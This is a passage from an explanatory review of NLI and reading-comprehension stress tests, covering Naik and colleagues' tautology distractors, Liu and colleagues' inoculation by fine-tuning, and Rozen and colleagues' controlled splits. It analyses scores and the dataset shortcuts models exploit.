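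MultiNLI contains few numbers, so the numerical test takes its premises from AQuA-RAT, a collection of algebra word problems. The researchers discarded problems with long solutions, split the others into sentences, and kept about 2,500 sentences that contained both a number and a named person, place or organization. Three rules then produce one hypothesis for each label. They work as follows for the premise "Jake can dig a well in 16 days":

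- For entailment, the program changes a number and puts "less than" before it if the new number is higher, or "more than" if it is lower. Jake can dig the well in less than 66 days.
- For contradiction, it either changes the number (66 days) or keeps it and puts one of the two phrases in front (less than 16 days), with equal probability.
- For neutral, it swaps the two sentences of the entailment pair. If Jake needs less than 66 days, he may or may not need 16.

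The resulting set has 7,596 pairs, a third for each label. In a sample of 100, at least two of three annotators agreed with the label on 91% of pairs, and the annotators found 98% trivial for people. Some pairs don't make sense. A preview of the data on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets, includes premises that are questions. In one pair, the premise is a question about how long a company takes to produce 100 barrels of oil, and the hypothesis is the same question about 700 barrels. The label is "contradiction", although neither sentence is a statement. The rules used to build the pairs also make some of the wording a clue to the label. Liu and colleagues later labelled about 82% of the pairs correctly with three rules about "more than" and "less than".

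### Why an always-true phrase keeps the label

The distraction tests rely on a fact of elementary logic. A tautology T is a statement that is true in every possible situation, so joining it to another statement with "and" changes nothing:

p ∧ T ≡ p  and  h ∧ T ≡ h

Adding a tautology T to the premise or the hypothesis doesn't change whether the premise entails the hypothesis, rules it out, or leaves it open. A program can therefore add T to every pair in the development set and keep the old labels without anyone having to check them.

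Naik and colleagues define a model's score for a given tautology a as

Adv(a) = (1/n) × Σᵢ 1{f(pᵢ, hᵢ, a) = cᵢ}

Here n is the number of pairs, f is the label the model gives pair i after the program attaches the phrase a, and cᵢ is the pair's original label. The term in braces is 1 if the two labels agree and 0 otherwise. A model may have a different score for each phrase.

A phrase that doesn't affect the logic of a sentence can still confuse readers, because they expect a statement to have a point. So the researchers asked three annotators to label altered pairs. Their labels agreed with the original ones on 91% of the word overlap pairs and 85% of the length mismatch pairs. The paper gives no figure for the negation test, which was later used for retraining, or for the same annotators' agreement with the original labels on unaltered pairs. Some MultiNLI labels are debatable even without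 the added phrases, so the phrases may have caused only part of the disagreement.

### The scores

Naik and colleagues tested six models, all of which encode each sentence separately. The table shows three of them: Nie and Bansal's model, an ensemble by Chen and colleagues that had won the 2017 competition overall, and a plain BiLSTM baseline. The last column shows results for the large version of BERT on the same tests, from *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo, 2020).

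| Accuracy (%), matched where applicable | Stacked BiLSTM | Chen ensemble | Plain BiLSTM | BERT (2020) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 74.2 | 73.7 | 70.2 | 86.0 |
| Antonymy | 15.1 | 11.6 | 13.2 | 64.6 |
| Numerical reasoning | 21.2 | 30.3 | 31.3 | 56.8 |
| Word overlap | 47.2 | 58.3 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Negation | 39.5 | 52.4 | 51.4 | 57.3 |
| Length mismatch | 48.2 | 63.7 | 49.7 | 83.7 |
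| Spelling error | 51.1 | 68.3 | 65.0 | 79.5 |

Random guessing among three labels would score 33%. The 2018 models scored far below that on antonymy, so they were consistently choosing a wrong label there.

The stacked BiLSTM scored highest of the six models on the original data and lowest on four of the tests. It lost 27 points on the word overlap test, twice as many as the plain BiLSTM. Its poor results may be partly due to the test design, since the researchers chose the test categories by reading this model's errors. They point to its reliance on word vectors to explain its result on the spelling test, since a misspelled word may lack a vector. The plain BiLSTM also uses word vectors but averages over the words of a sentence, which would dilute the effect of a single misspelled word.

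BERT did much better on antonymy, length mismatch and spelling. On word overlap and negation, it scored only four to six points above the plain BiLSTM, although it led by almost 16 points on the original data.

### What the tests measure

The tests are named after the error categories, and some of the names are misleading. The word overlap category covers two opposite mistakes, predicting entailment when overlap is high and predicting neutral when it is low. The word overlap test can provoke only the second, because the added phrase lowers the overlap. In the example about the country's turbulent history, three of the six words in the hypothesis ("history", "has" and "turbulent") also occur in the premise. Adding "and true is true" to the end lowers the proportion to three of ten.

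Naik and colleagues concluded that their models take similar wording as a sign of entailment and fall back on neutral without it. Their evidence was the share of errors in which a model wrongly answered "neutral". Multiplying these shares by the error rates gives the errors as a percentage of all matched pairs:

| Errors, % of all pairs | Wrongly neutral, original | Wrongly neutral, word overlap | Other errors, original | Other errors, word overlap |
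|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain BiLSTM | 11.5 | 35.8 | 18.3 | 7.2 |
| Chen ensemble | 8.7 | 35.3 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Stacked BiLSTM | 8.6 | 22.8 | 17.2 | 30.0 |

The explanation fits the first two models well. The phrase pushed them so strongly towards neutral that their other errors fell by more than half. The stacked BiLSTM also made more false neutral errors, but its other errors rose by almost as much, which a shift towards neutral doesn't explain.

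On the negation test, the researchers found no increase in entailed or neutral pairs labelled as contradictions, even though every hypothesis contained "not". A model that treats negation as a sign of contradiction should have labelled more pairs that way. Errors shifted towards neutral again, as on the word overlap test, and the researchers suggested that the extra words "false", "is" and "true" mattered more than the negation. Still, all six models scored lower with "and false is not true" than with "and true is true", by six points on average. The negation phrase contains "false" and "not" and is one word longer, so the test can't show which difference lowered the scores.

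The results for later models also complicate the overlap explanation. Aspillaga and colleagues report that over 90% of the errors on the negation test made by BERT and by XLNet, another pre-trained model, were entailments labelled as neutral. RoBERTa mostly made the opposite mistake, labelling neutral pairs as entailments, which neither lower overlap nor a negation cue would predict. The researchers also added "and true is true" to the hypothesis between one and five times. One copy lowered XLNet's accuracy by about 20%, but each further copy raised it until it had almost recovered. If low overlap were the cause, five copies should have lowered accuracy the most. The phrase may be easier for the model to recognise as filler when it is repeated.

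For length mismatch, the program instead adds 20 words to the premise and leaves the hypothesis unchanged, so every hypothesis word that had a match in the premise still has one. That may be why BERT, which can compare the two sentences word by word, lost only 2.3 points. The plain BiLSTM, which has to compress the whole premise into one vector, lost 20.5 points.

The antonymy test comes closest to testing the other half of the word overlap category. The two sentences in each pair differ by one word, so they overlap almost completely, and every pair is a contradiction. A model that equates high overlap with entailment will get nearly all of them wrong, whatever it knows about antonyms. On matched pairs, 99.8% of the Chen ensemble's errors were false entailments. But a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 100%. Pairs with a synonym in place of the antonym would have exposed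 both strategies.

The models seem to have learned some individual antonyms. Naik and colleagues compared the best and worst models on this test. Of the antonym pairs that both models got right, 89.8% had occurred in contradictions in the training data, compared with 57.2% of the pairs that both got wrong. The researchers interpreted this as success on familiar pairs and failure to generalise to new ones. But familiarity was not enough, since more than half of the pairs that both models got wrong had also occurred in training contradictions.

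High overlap also explains most failures on the numerical test. The plain and the stacked BiLSTM made 4,337 errors in common, and 78% were false entailments. Many of the rest were entailments with "more than" or "less than" that the models labelled as contradictions, perhaps because crowdworkers had often used these phrases to write contradictions. *EQUATE* (Ravichander, Naik and colleagues, 2019) included the test in a larger benchmark for reasoning about quantities, but only as a "synthetic sanity check". The test requires a model to compare numbers but not to solve the algebra problem.

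### Retraining on "and false is not true"

Naik and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They copied every pair in the MultiNLI training set, added "and false is not true" to the end of each copy's hypothesis, and kept the label the same. They retrained the plain and the stacked BiLSTM on the originals and the copies together. The training data therefore contained the phrase hundreds of thousands of times, far more often than in the later inoculation experiments.

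They tested the retrained models on the original development set, on the negation test, and on a new test with a different tautology, "green is not red".

| Accuracy (%), matched | Plain BiLSTM before | Plain BiLSTM after | Stacked BiLSTM before | Stacked BiLSTM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original development set | 70.2 | 70.2 | 74.2 | 66.6 |
| "and false is not true" | 51.4 | 68.9 | 39.5 | 49.3 |
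| "green is not red" | not reported | 49.0 | not reported | 49.9 |

The retrained plain BiLSTM recovered 17.5 of the 18.8 points it had lost on the negation test, without doing worse on the original data. With the new phrase it scored 49.0, almost 20 points lower than with the old one. Results on the mismatched set were similar, at 70.4 with the old phrase and 49.3 with the new one. Both phrases are short, true and irrelevant, and both contain "is not", but the model had learned to disregard only the one it was trained on.

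Little in the training data required the model to learn more. Every pair appeared with the same label both with and without the phrase, so ignoring those five words was enough to reduce the loss. Ignoring all additions would have increased the loss, because an added detail, such as the stick that the puppies want to catch, often makes a hypothesis neutral. To disregard "green is not red" but still take account of the stick, a model has to recognise that the first is true regardless of the premise, and it can't learn to make that distinction from one fixed phrase.

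The paper doesn't report how the models scored on "green is not red" before retraining, so readers can't tell whether retraining raised or lowered that score. If the plain BiLSTM had started at 40, about half of its gain on the old phrase would have carried over. If it had started at 57, its score with "and true is true", retraining would have made it worse on the new phrase. The AddSentMod experiment on SQuAD did include this baseline, which makes it stronger evidence that little carries over. The NLI figures do show a 20-point difference between the two phrases after retraining.

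The stacked BiLSTM's results are harder to interpret. The paper says that its performance got worse on all tests, but the paper's own tables show a rise on the negation test from 39.5 to 49.3. Only the score on the original data fell, by 7.6 points. The model also did about equally well on the old and new phrases, so there is no sign that it learned a rule specific to the old one. Oddly, it still lost 17 points when the phrase appeared, despite having so many training examples of it. The paper doesn't explain this, and the training itself may have gone badly. The evidence for a phrase-specific shortcut therefore comes from one model.

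### A missing skill or an unfamiliar phrase

Naik and colleagues concluded that people ignore such distractions naturally and that "models should not have to train on the specific distraction to succeed". On this view, the recovered score of 68.9 is not evidence of better language understanding, because the skill that matters is coping with unfamiliar irrelevant text.

However, hardly anyone ends a sentence with "and false is not true". A model trained on ordinary sentences has had no chance to learn how to handle it, so a low score may reflect the unusual input more than an inability to draw inferences. Liu and colleagues took roughly this view, attributing failures on the word overlap and negation tests to gaps in the training data. *MERGE* (2025) similarly objects that extensive changes to sentences in NLI benchmarks can lower scores by breaking a heuristic that models use, such as word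 overlap, without any failure of reasoning.

The objection weakens the claim that these models could not reason about the sentences. It doesn't make the benchmark scores more trustworthy, since a model whose accuracy falls by 20 points when a heuristic breaks was getting many of its answers from that heuristic. It also doesn't fully account for the retrained BiLSTM, which had seen the same pointless true statement at the end of half its training hypotheses and still scored lower on "green is not red" than it had on either published phrase before retraining. Wang and Bansal had trained on varied distractors, but the researchers here retrained on only one tautology, so the experiment can't show whether the model or its training data was the limit.

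## 2019: Inoculation by fine-tuning and its three outcomes

Naik and colleagues had retrained their models on an altered copy of every MultiNLI training pair. Liu and colleagues used at most 1,000 challenge examples, because they wanted to see how quickly a model recovers and whether it pays for the recovery on its original task. The name of their method comes from medicine. The model is the patient, the challenge examples are a small dose of the pathogen, and a weakness that disappears after slight exposure has different implications from one that persists, much as a treatable disease does from an untreatable one. (The "inoculation prompting" of 2025, which changes the instructions in a language model's training examples to keep it from acquiring an unwanted trait, is a different technique.)

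### The procedure

The method requires an original dataset and a challenge dataset, each split into a training set and a test set. The challenge training set can be small.

1. Train a model on the original dataset and test it on both test sets. The difference between the two scores is the performance gap.
2. Draw random samples of different sizes, up to 1,000 examples, from the challenge training data. The samples are nested, so the sample of 5 is part of the sample of 100, which is part of the sample of 1,000. A larger sample therefore adds examples without replacing any.
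3. For each sample size, continue training the model on the challenge examples alone.
4. During this training, keep measuring the score on the original development set. When it stops improving, halve the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Stop when the score has not improved for five epochs (passes through the sample).
5. Test the resulting model on both test sets again.

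Liu and colleagues used the original development set in step 4 for two reasons. A development set of challenge examples would have let them use more challenge data than the sample size indicates, and the original set shows whether the model has completely forgotten its first task. However, the stopping rule doesn't prevent a loss on the original data. Both NLI models and BiDAF performed much worse on it after fine-tuning on one of the challenge datasets, and QANet showed the same trend as BiDAF.

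The researchers repeated the fine-tuning with several starting learning rates, from 0.00001 to 0.01 for reading comprehension and from 0.000001 to 0.01 for NLI. For each model and sample size, they reported the challenge score of the run that did best on the challenge data. This partly undoes the precaution in step 4, since challenge scores now determine which run is reported. It may also exaggerate how much inoculation lowers the original scores, if those scores come from the same runs. Suppose one learning rate closes 58% of the gap and loses 2 points on the original data, while another closes 60% and loses 7. The procedure selects the second, although most developers would prefer the first.

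The researchers used ESIM and decomposable attention for NLI, and BiDAF and QANet for SQuAD. For four of the five NLI tests, the fine-tuning examples were altered pairs from the MultiNLI training set, so the models had already seen the unaltered pairs. The numerical reasoning test had no training set, so the researchers sampled 1,000 of its 7,596 pairs for fine-tuning and tested the models on the other 6,596.

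### Measuring how much of the gap closes

Let O₀ and C₀ be a model's scores on the original and challenge test sets before inoculation, and Oₖ and Cₖ its scores after fine-tuning on k challenge examples. Then

share of the gap closed = (Cₖ − C₀) / (O₀ − C₀)

loss on the original data = O₀ − Oₖ

The BiDAF model that Jia and Liang retrained can serve as an example, although they trained it differently. Retraining closed (70.4 − 34.8) / (75.8 − 34.8) = 35.6 / 41.0, or 87%, of the gap on AddSent. It lowered the score on the original data by 75.8 − 75.1 = 0.7 points.

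The denominator is the gap between the two scores before inoculation, as Liu and colleagues define it. Comparing only the scores after inoculation could be misleading. If a model starts at 80 on the original data and 50 on the challenge data, and ends at 65 on both, the final scores show no gap. But the challenge score has risen by only half of the original 30-point gap, and the score on the original data has fallen by 15 points.

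The ratio is also unreliable when the gap is small. With a gap of 2.5 points, a one-point change is 40% of the gap.

### What the researchers infer from each outcome

| | Share of the gap closed | Score on the original data | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | All or nearly all | Unchanged | The original dataset lacked variety, and the challenge did not reveal a weakness in this type of model |
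| Outcome 2 | None | Unchanged | This type of model has a fundamental weakness |
| Outcome 3 | Any | Lower | The challenge data somehow contradict the original data |

Liu and colleagues call Outcome 3 less clear than the other two. They suggest that the labels may occur in different proportions in the two datasets, or that one dataset may have artefacts that the other lacks. *Diversify Your Datasets* (2019), a later study of NLI challenge datasets, suggests that the model may have overfitted, adapting too closely to the few examples it saw last.

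These explanations lead to different predictions. If the model has overfitted, including original examples in the extra training should prevent much of the loss. If the two datasets contradict each other, a model can do well on both only by telling them apart. Liu and colleagues also note that results can fall between the three outcomes, in which case they need closer analysis.

### Results on the six datasets

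| Challenge dataset | Share of the gap closed | Score on the original data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Over 90% by ESIM with 100 examples, nearly all by both models | Stayed high | 1 |
| Negation | Over 90% by ESIM with 100 examples, nearly all by both models | Stayed high | 1 |
| Spelling error | Little by either model | Unchanged | 2 |
| Length mismatch | Little by either model | Unchanged | 2 |
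| Numerical reasoning | All by ESIM with 100 examples and by decomposable attention with 750 | Substantially lower | 3 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | Over 60% by BiDAF with 400 examples, similar trend for QANet | 7% lower for BiDAF | 3 |

The NLI results on the mismatched set were similar.

On word overlap and negation, 100 examples are less than 0.03% of the MultiNLI training data. Naik and colleagues' plain BiLSTM had closed 93% of its gap on the negation test after training on hundreds of thousands of altered pairs. ESIM is a stronger model, so the comparison is rough, but nearly all of those pairs were probably unnecessary. Liu and colleagues concluded that the two tests are hard because the training data lacks similar examples, which models can easily learn to handle, and not because the models can't capture the meaning of the sentences.

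The spelling test gave the opposite result. Naik and colleagues had suspected that the word vectors were the cause, so Liu and colleagues built a second version of ESIM that also reads each word letter by letter with a small recurrent network. Both versions showed a similar trend, and Liu and colleagues inferred that ESIM's weakness goes beyond how it represents words.

Before fine-tuning, ESIM scored only 2.5 points lower on length mismatch than on the original data, and the gap remained afterward.

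On Adversarial SQuAD, BiDAF's original score fell by either 7 F1 points or 7% of its previous score, which would be about 5 points. Liu and colleagues think the model probably exploited the distractor's fixed place at the end of the paragraph. They cite Jia and Liang's retraining experiment as evidence, but did not test this by moving the distractor themselves.

The numerical result surprised Liu and colleagues most. Naik and colleagues had concluded that their models could not reason about numbers or quantifiers, yet ESIM closed the whole gap after fine-tuning on 100 examples. Liu's team doubted that a model could learn to reason about numbers from so few examples, so they looked for an easier way it could have got the labels right.

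### Three rules for the numerical test

They found that the position of "more than" or "less than" is enough to predict most of the labels. The table below sorts all 7,596 pairs by where either phrase occurs, using the counts in their appendix. It swaps "premise" and "hypothesis" relative to the appendix, for reasons explained below.

| Where "more than" or "less than" occurs | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Label under the rules |
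|---|---|---|---|---|
| In neither sentence | 0 | 0 | 1,235 | Contradiction |
| In the premise | 66 | 2,532 | 66 | Neutral |
| In the hypothesis only | 2,466 | 0 | 1,231 | Entailment |

The three rules label 1,235 + 2,532 + 2,466 = 6,233 pairs correctly, or 82%. The appendix gives 2,446 for the last group in one place, but only 2,466 is consistent with the appendix's total. The rules don't use the numbers themselves or anything else in the sentences.

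A score of about five sixths follows from the way Naik and colleagues generated the pairs. From every source sentence, they made one pair with each label. The program added the phrase to the hypothesis in every entailment pair and in half of the contradictions, and the neutral pairs have it in the premise because they are entailment pairs in reverse order. One sixth of all pairs therefore have no phrase, and all of these are contradictions. One third have it in the premise, and all of these are neutral. The remaining half have it in the hypothesis, and two thirds of these are entailments. A program that chooses the most common label in each group should get the following share right:

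1/6 + 1/3 + (1/2 × 2/3) = 5/6 ≈ 83.3%

That would be 6,330 pairs, 97 more than the actual 6,233. The difference comes from source sentences that already contain one of the phrases. A preview of the data on Hugging Face includes one that begins "If Mary received $800 more than Harry did". All three pairs made from such a sentence have a phrase in the premise, so the rules label all three neutral, which is correct for one of them.

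The counts imply 66 such sentences. The other 2,466 source sentences yield 7,398 pairs, and five sixths of these is 6,165. Adding one correct answer for each of the 66 sentences gives 6,231, two fewer than the actual total. The difference is due to chance, because the program chose between the two kinds of contradiction at random and produced 1,235 of one and 1,231 of the other.

This calculation works only if the appendix has swapped "premise" and "hypothesis". Liu and colleagues write that a phrase such as "less than" indicates neutral when it is in the hypothesis and entailment when it is in the premise. The generation rules imply the reverse, and so does the example pair in their paper, in which the premise that Tim has 350 pounds of cement entails the hypothesis that he has less than 750.

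The data preview agrees with the generation rules. It has 11 complete pairs from this test: three entailments with the phrase in the hypothesis, one neutral pair with it in the premise, and seven contradictions, three with the phrase in the hypothesis and four without it. The corrected rules label eight of the 11 pairs correctly, while the rules as printed label only four correctly. The preview is weaker evidence than the counts because it shows a copy that other people made, apparently from the benchmark by Ravichander and colleagues.

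The mix-up doesn't affect the 82%, because swapping the two names leaves the counts unchanged. But anyone who applied the printed rules to the data would get about 17% right, half the accuracy of random guessing.

A model could solve most of the remaining pairs with a fourth rule, which Liu and colleagues do not mention. When the program adds a phrase to make a contradiction, it leaves the number unchanged, as in "16 days" and "less than 16 days". When it makes an entailment, it always changes the number, as in "16 days" and "less than 66 days". A model that finds the phrase in the hypothesis only has to check whether the numbers are the same. If the program followed its rules throughout, the four rules together would label about 98% of the pairs correctly, and they do label all 11 pairs in the preview correctly. None of these rules requires a model to know which of two numbers is larger.

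ESIM may not have needed the fourth rule to close the gap. Judging by Gururangan and colleagues' figures, it scores about 74% on matched MultiNLI, so it would have to score about the same on the numerical test to close the gap completely. The first three rules alone give 82% on that test.

Liu and colleagues conclude from this that when a model easily recovers on a challenge dataset but gets worse on the original one, the challenge dataset probably tests only a narrow aspect of a phenomenon. Even that description overstates what the numerical test measures, because a model can do well on it without comparing quantities.

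### Which shortcuts lower the original score

Liu and colleagues looked for the numerical shortcut because ESIM had recovered so easily, but the models' losses on MultiNLI were a further sign of it. A shortcut doesn't always leave such a sign. Suppose that fine-tuning teaches a model to respond in a fixed way to some feature of the input. Let q be the share of original test examples that have this feature, and let a and a′ be the model's accuracy on those examples before and after fine-tuning. If the model treats all other examples as before, then

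loss on the original data = q × (a − a′)

If the feature never occurs in the original data, q is zero and so is the loss. The table applies this to three of the constructions. The last column shows roughly how much a model would lose if it followed the shortcut on every example with the feature.

| Shortcut | Examples affected in the original data | Largest likely loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore "and false is not true" | Practically none | None |
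| Never take an answer from the last sentence | One fifth, if paragraphs have five sentences and answers are spread evenly | About 15 F1 points |
| Answer "contradiction" if neither sentence contains "more than" or "less than" | Nearly all | About 40 points |

The third figure is so large because the rule depends on the absence of a phrase. MultiNLI contains few numbers, so nearly all of its pairs lack both phrases. A model that followed the rule everywhere would label nearly all of them as contradictions and get about a third right, compared with about 74% before.

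The difference between Outcome 1 and Outcome 3 therefore doesn't show whether a model has learned a shortcut. A shortcut that depends on an added phrase absent from the original data doesn't change the score on the original test set, so it looks like Outcome 1, but a shortcut that depends on something common in the original data can lower that score and look like Outcome 3. The more artificial the added phrase, the less likely the original test set is to reveal a shortcut based on it.

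For example, Naik and colleagues' plain BiLSTM closed nearly the whole gap on the negation test and lost nothing on the original data, which is Outcome 1. But its score was almost 20 points lower when the test used a different tautology.

The decomposable attention model provides another argument, which doesn't depend on a second phrase. Since it takes no account of word order, it must give the same label to these two hypotheses, which contain exactly the same words:

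- "The country's history has been turbulent and false is not true."
- "The country's history has not been turbulent and false is true."

The first makes the original claim and adds a tautology, while the second denies the claim and adds an absurdity. The model cannot distinguish a "not" in the claim from one in the added phrase, yet inoculation almost completely closed its gap on the negation test. A model can therefore do well on this test after inoculation without identifying what a negation applies to.

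Part of Liu and colleagues' conclusion still holds. If a model can pass a challenge by learning to ignore five words, its earlier failure was not evidence that it couldn't understand the sentences. But they also say that Outcome 1 reveals a lack of variety in the original dataset, which suggests adding more varied examples. Adding examples with the same phrase would raise the challenge score but might not help the model with any other irrelevant text.

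### The effect of training order

Even a shortcut that depends on a common feature can leave the original score unchanged if the model learns to apply it selectively. For example, a model could use the three numerical rules only on sentences that look like algebra problems and treat all other pairs as before. Whether it learns to do this depends partly on whether the extra training includes original examples.

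Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BiDAF on challenge examples alone. The last sentence in these examples is always a distractor, so the rule "never take an answer from the last sentence" works every time. Jia and Liang trained BiDAF from scratch on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs. The same rule would often have failed on the originals, so the mixture favours the more selective rule described earlier, of rejecting the last sentence only if another sentence also resembles the question.

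| BiDAF | Share of the gap closed | Loss on original SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 400 challenge examples (Liu and colleagues) | Over 60% | 7% |
| Trained from scratch on mixed data (Jia and Liang) | 87% | 0.7 F1 points |

By Liu and colleagues' criteria, the first result is Outcome 3 and the second is close to Outcome 1. Both models probably relied on the distractor's position, but only the first model's score on the original data gave any sign of it. When Jia and Liang moved the distractor to the start and changed the fake answers, the second model did almost as badly as it had before the extra training. Without that test, a researcher who had only the second result would probably conclude that SQuAD lacked variety and that the extra training had fixed the problem.

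The experiments differ in more than the order of training. Jia and Liang trained on an altered copy of nearly every training question, while Liu and colleagues used 400 examples. Jia and Liang also tested on AddSent, which picks whichever of several distractors hurts each model most, while Liu and colleagues used examples that don't depend on the model. To isolate the effect of order, a researcher could fine-tune the same trained BiDAF twice, once on 400 challenge examples alone and once on the same 400 mixed with original ones, but neither team did this.

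Still, the mixed training shows that BiDAF can do well on both datasets at once. This suggests that its performance fell in the inoculation experiment because of overfitting rather than a contradiction between the datasets. The answers in the two datasets are consistent, since Jia and Liang designed the distractors to leave the right answer unchanged. The numerical test is likewise consistent with MultiNLI, because the same definitions of entailment, neutral and contradiction give the correct labels in both. The shortcut contradicts the original data, but learning to compare numbers should not make a model worse at judging other sentences.

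### What an unchanged score shows

Outcome 2 is supposed to identify a fundamental weakness of the model, but the length mismatch result for ESIM is a poor example of one. ESIM loses only 2.5 points of accuracy when a program adds 20 words to the premise, so it already copes well with long premises. The gap may persist because the model has so little left to learn from the altered pairs.

The length test uses the same phrase as the word overlap test, "and true is true". Both models quickly learned to cope with one copy of it in the hypothesis, but neither improved much with five copies added to the premise. Liu and colleagues do not explain this. The word overlap result suggests that the models can probably learn to disregard the phrase, so the difference must have something to do with its position or repetition, or with how much accuracy each model had lost before fine-tuning.

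The spelling result is stronger evidence, because the researchers tried several learning rates, reported the best, and also tested the version of ESIM that reads letters. But it may show only that 1,000 examples are too few. The negation test adds the same five words to every hypothesis, so 100 examples contain 100 copies of what the model has to learn. Misspellings vary much more. Swapping neighbouring letters can misspell a seven-letter word in up to six ways, and the program can also replace a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard. Most misspelled words in the test set will not appear in the fine-tuning sample, so memorising those in the sample would help very little.

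The ESIM that reads words letter by letter could in principle learn what the misspelling "ordets" has in common with "orders", but it was trained on MultiNLI, where most words are spelled correctly. A thousand misspellings may not be enough to change how it reads words. Fine-tuning also ends when the score on the original development set stops improving, even if the model is still getting better on misspelled text. An experiment with 100,000 misspelled pairs would help show whether ESIM cannot learn to handle misspellings or only learns slowly.

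The contrast between Outcomes 1 and 2 may therefore reflect how repetitive a challenge dataset is. If every example adds the same phrase to the hypothesis, a model can recover after seeing a few of them, whether or not it has learned a general skill. A model has to learn something more general when the change differs from example to example, and a small sample may not be enough even for a model capable of learning it. The method would then lead researchers to attribute the first weakness to the training data and the second to the model, although the difference came from how the examples were made.

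### Skewed labels

The main limitation that Liu and colleagues name is that the method assumes reasonably balanced labels in the challenge training data. If nearly all examples have the same label, the model will learn to give that label every time, so it will do very well on the challenge set and badly on the original data. This is Outcome 3, but it does little to explain why the model failed at first. Liu and colleagues therefore left out the antonymy test, in which every pair is a contradiction. They add that even a result caused by unbalanced labels would be a sign that the challenge dataset covers a limited phenomenon.

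Balanced labels are not enough to avoid the problem, though. The numerical test has 2,532 pairs for each label, but 95% of the pairs with "more than" or "less than" in the premise are neutral. Poliak and colleagues' measure, the share of examples with a given word that have a given label, would miss part of this pattern if applied only to the hypothesis, because it matters which sentence contains the phrase. Before fine-tuning on a challenge dataset, researchers would need to check the labels against simple features of both sentences, including features that the construction procedure introduced.

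## 2019–2020: Testing whether the recovered score reflects the skill

Later in 2019, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues objected in *Diversify Your Datasets* that inoculation cannot distinguish a model that has learned a skill from one that has adapted to a particular set of examples. They kept the fine-tuning step, but built training and test sets that differ in one chosen respect, such as the verb, sentence complexity or the size of the numbers. If the score doesn't drop when that feature changes, the model has learned something that doesn't depend on it.

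### Changing the verbs, the syntax and the numbers

The researchers tested two skills in a BERT model trained on MultiNLI. The first is dative alternation, the choice between "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". The second is comparing numbers after "more than" and "less than".

For the dative examples, they took sentences from the MultiNLI training set, such as "Even our noble Saudi allies aren't willing to lend us their air bases", and turned each into a template with at least four gaps. Crowdworkers wrote six fillings for each gap, and a program combined them into hundreds of premises. One premise is "The allies across the sea have promised to lend Italy some of their land." The program then made three hypotheses, which end as follows:

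- "lend some of their land to Italy" (entailment)
- "lend some of their land" (entailment)
- "lend Italy" (contradiction)

The number examples work in a similar way. Given that a marriage lasted more than 7 years, the claim that it lasted more than 2 is an entailment, the claim that it lasted less than 5 is a contradiction, and the claim that it lasted 8 is neutral. There are 28 dative templates with 91,000 pairs, and 30 number templates with 602,000.

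Before any extra training, BERT did badly on both sets.

| Accuracy (%) of BERT trained on MultiNLI | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 83.56 | 84.12 | 86.37 | 84.66 |
| Dative alternation | 99.92 | – | 2.25 | 50.78 |
| Numerical reasoning | 50.25 | 1.69 | 55.31 | 39.77 |

A model would get the dative score by answering "entailment" nearly every time, and the two sentences in each pair do share almost all their words.

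Rozen and colleagues first inoculated the model in the ordinary way, with different templates for training and testing. After 4,000 dative examples, accuracy on the contradictions had risen to about 90%, while performance on MultiNLI had fallen by about 2%. BERT needed more examples for the numbers, about 10,000 to do reasonably well and 100,000 to come close to a perfect score, and its performance on MultiNLI fell by up to 6.5%. The researchers read both results as Outcome 1, a gap in the original training data, although the loss in the second case is large enough that it could also be read as Outcome 3.

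They then controlled how the training and test sets differed. For the datives, they sorted the templates by length and grammatical depth. Models did well on simple test sentences whatever they had trained on. On complex test sentences, models trained on simple sentences did worse than those trained on complex ones. Changing the verb made little difference when the templates stayed the same, so what models learned about one verb carried over to others.

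That is a real success for fine-tuning, but the construction also permits an easy rule that works for any verb. In the example above, "lend" is followed by "Italy" in both the premise and the contradiction, but by "some of their land" in both entailments. A model could therefore label a pair a contradiction whenever the words after the verb match, without working out who receives what. It would still have to find the right verb, which is harder in a long sentence, and this would fit the weaker transfer from simple to complex syntax. Premises such as "They lend some of their land to Italy" would show whether a model uses this rule, because they entail "They lend some of their land" even though the words right after the verb match.

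In the tests with numbers, sentence complexity changed accuracy by at most 3.2% after 3,000 examples, but the range of the numbers had a much larger effect. The researchers trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on the same templates with numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299. Accuracy on those other ranges stayed below 70% even after 20,000 examples and seemed to have stopped rising. It was much higher on new examples with numbers from 30 to 49.

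There are only 380 ordered pairs of different numbers between 30 and 49, so 20,000 examples can show the model each pair about 50 times. Rozen and colleagues suspect that the model mostly memorised which number in each pair is larger. They concluded that it has an inherent weakness with numbers, which contradicts the conclusion drawn from ordinary inoculation on the same skill.

Even a score just under 70% may owe little to comparing numbers. Consider a model that looks only at the two phrases. It answers "contradiction" if neither sentence has "more than" or "less than", "entailment" if the hypothesis has one of them and the premise has the same one or none, and "neutral" otherwise. The program makes 22 kinds of hypothesis, of which 4 are entailments, 6 neutral and 12 contradictions. By the logic of the phrases, the rule gets all 4 entailments right, 4 of the neutral kinds and probably 2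 of the contradictions. With equally many pairs for each label, and the kinds equally common within a label, its accuracy would be

(4/4 + 4/6 + 2/12) / 3 ≈ 61%

Rozen and colleagues don't report a baseline of this sort, so it's unclear how much of the remaining few points came from the numbers.

Still, their results don't fully support the phrase "inherent weakness". In the first experiment, the numbers ran from 2 to 999, which makes nearly a million ordered pairs. If the program drew them evenly, 100,000 examples covered at most about a tenth of those pairs, yet the model came close to a perfect score. It can't have done that by memorising pairs, so it must have learned something about where each number stands in the order. But it had seen each number about 200 times in training, and the researchers did not test this model on numbers above 999. The failure outside 30 to 49 is better evidence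 that BERT learns a narrow rule from a narrow range than that it can't learn a wider one.

### Recovery on tests from the same templates

Two other studies of 2019 reported almost complete recovery, and in both the test examples came from the same templates as the training examples.

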